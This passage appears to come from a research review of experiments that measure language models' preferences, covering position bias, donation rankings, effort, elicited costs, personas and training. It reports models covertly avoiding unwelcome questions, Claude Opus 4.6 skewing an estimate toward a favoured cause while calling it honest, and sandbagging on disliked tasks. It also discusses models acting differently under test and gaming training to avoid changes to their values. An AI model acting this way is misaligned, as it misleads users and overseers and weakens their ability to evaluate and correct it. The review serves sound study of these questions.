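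In a further analysis of 514 questions and 15 features, models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The penalty was 310 Elo points, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user. But they used each model's own labels to decide which questions had unwelcome answers. A model that avoids a question for some other reason might also be more likely to label its answer as unwelcome, which would exaggerate the effect.

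Position bias was sometimes much larger than any of these preferences. On the job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking a task were 257 times higher when that task was listed first. Models that could reason before answering had smaller position biases on average, although Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning increased the bias in each of four models.

Position bias also affects the finding that coherence rises with capability, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw picks. When they left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles on questions weakened slightly, from −0.67 to −0.60. On job tasks, it was −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. They keep the biased models in their main results because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but it means that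 part of the trend reflects the position of the options rather than the tasks themselves.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos also report task preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards cover only five task features: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The Claude 4 card includes an option to do neither task, which most experiments lack, and fixes its score at zero. A negative score for a task means the model prefers doing nothing to doing that task. Without that option, a low score for real estate work shows only that the model prefers other work.

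### From choices to other behaviour

A fitted ranking predicts a model's choices better when the new task is closer to the original choice. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ranked 72 potential donation recipients by the preferences of each of five models. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference rankings. This is not very surprising, because asking which organisation a model prefers and which one deserves a donation are nearly the same question. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

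Refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the donation question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Evidence that preferences affect the quality of models' work was mixed. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

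Zhou and Ackerman's test of effort, described in the first section, was more controlled. They fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a group, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. Some of the 94.4% accuracy therefore comes from predicting that a model will rank saving 60 members above saving one. Accuracy was 92.1% for policies, which have no such numbers.

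Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports. It was promised an outcome from the top or bottom third of its own ranking if it won a competition judged by three other models.

| What the researchers changed | Work compared | How often judges preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high instead of low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added an instruction to try hard | With the instruction | 76.8% |
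| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first row may mean that the models have no general preference for these outcomes, only a consistent way of answering questions about them. Several checks support this. A larger gap in utility did not lead to better work, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The other three rows also show that the judges and tasks could detect changes in quality.

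The test may also have missed a real preference. A model might doubt that a sponsor would save 60 lives because of an essay, or it might treat the quality of its work as something that rewards should not affect. Even if it believed the offer, better writing would improve its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The instruction to try hard is also an imperfect comparison. It made incident reports about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer, so it may have told the models what kind of text to write instead of drawing on effort they were holding back. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which does not rule out an effect about an eighth the size of the instruction's.

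*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this second reading. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and a bad cause would receive one if it fell on the other. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

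Here the model could decide the outcome by changing one number, whereas in the competition it could only make the outcome more likely. In another test, models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. Many were more likely to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a tool that could make the choice random. A smaller, exploratory test found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

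So preferences can affect behaviour outside explicit choices, at least when they concern good and bad causes. But no experiment here shows that models work harder because of the finer distinctions in Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, such as between lives in Kenya and lives in Russia.

Economic games also test whether preferences carry over from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict choices in the last round of each game, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models kept for themselves.

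### Beliefs, prompts and personas

When outcomes are uncertain, an observer needs to know what the model believes before inferring what it prefers. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease after assigning it a 30% probability. If the model minimises expected loss, it must treat a missed case as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.7/0.3 is about 2.3. If it had actually assigned a 60% probability, the same diagnosis would only show that it treats a missed case as at least 0.67 times as bad.

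Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability of a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They used these decisions to estimate the costs of each kind of error and of deferring, which identifies only the ratios between the costs. They also asked the models to state the costs they used. The table shows how often the models made the decision that each set of costs implied.

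| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Even so, the reported costs do badly. Those that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched the decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three possible decisions at random.

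Highly consistent behaviour can still leave the costs poorly identified. In some settings, the models deferred almost every time. Any cost function that assigns a low enough cost to deferring fits this behaviour, whatever the ratio between the costs of missed cases and false alarms.

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference. Repeating a model's own probability in the prompt should not change what it believes or wants, yet it made the models defer less and changed the implied costs. Supplying the correct probability instead changed the costs again, so the researchers could not predict the result by updating only the models' beliefs. The costs describe a model's decisions under one prompt, and an observer who changes the prompt has to estimate them again.

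Giving a model a persona can change its preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which tasks they would choose. It identified a direction in that activity that tracks preferences as they change with the prompt, which suggests that personas share some of the same internal mechanisms. But because preferences can change with the persona, a ranking fitted to the default assistant may not apply to another persona of the same model.

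### Choices shaped by testing and training

A model may choose differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their results less than it threatens most evaluations, because their models had to do the work they chose and most of the choices had no obvious right answer. Their argument is convincing for Roman numerals and crossword clues but less so for obscene questions, since a model trained to be harmless could easily guess which choice its developers would want. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, more test data will not help, because the statistical guarantees apply only to menus like those in the sample.

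Models can also express a preference after they appear to have made their choice. For example, a model with doubts about a task might accept it and then do the work badly without saying so. An observer who recorded only whether the model accepted or refused would miss this third option.

This could affect even experiments that require models to carry out their choices. Wang and colleagues read each choice from the first line of the reply and cut off the job tasks after 300 tokens, too early to judge most of the work.

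Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work when success would bring about an outcome the models ranked high, but did worse work when success would fund something harmful. These results hint that objections may reduce a model's effort more readily than attractive outcomes increase it. If so, offering rewards is a poor way to detect preferences, and researchers should look for tasks that a model does unusually badly.

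Training creates a different difficulty, because a model's answers can affect how training changes it. A model might give the answer it thinks training will reward, instead of the one it believes is right, only because it predicts that any other answer would lead to changes in its values.

Choices made during training would then be hard to interpret. As with the cleaning robot's buttons, the model chooses a package, here an answer together with its expected effect on the model's future behaviour. A model that gives the expected answer may prefer that answer, or it may prefer not to be changed. An observer could try to distinguish these preferences by offering the same choice with and without training on the result, but this works only if the model believes what it is told about the training.
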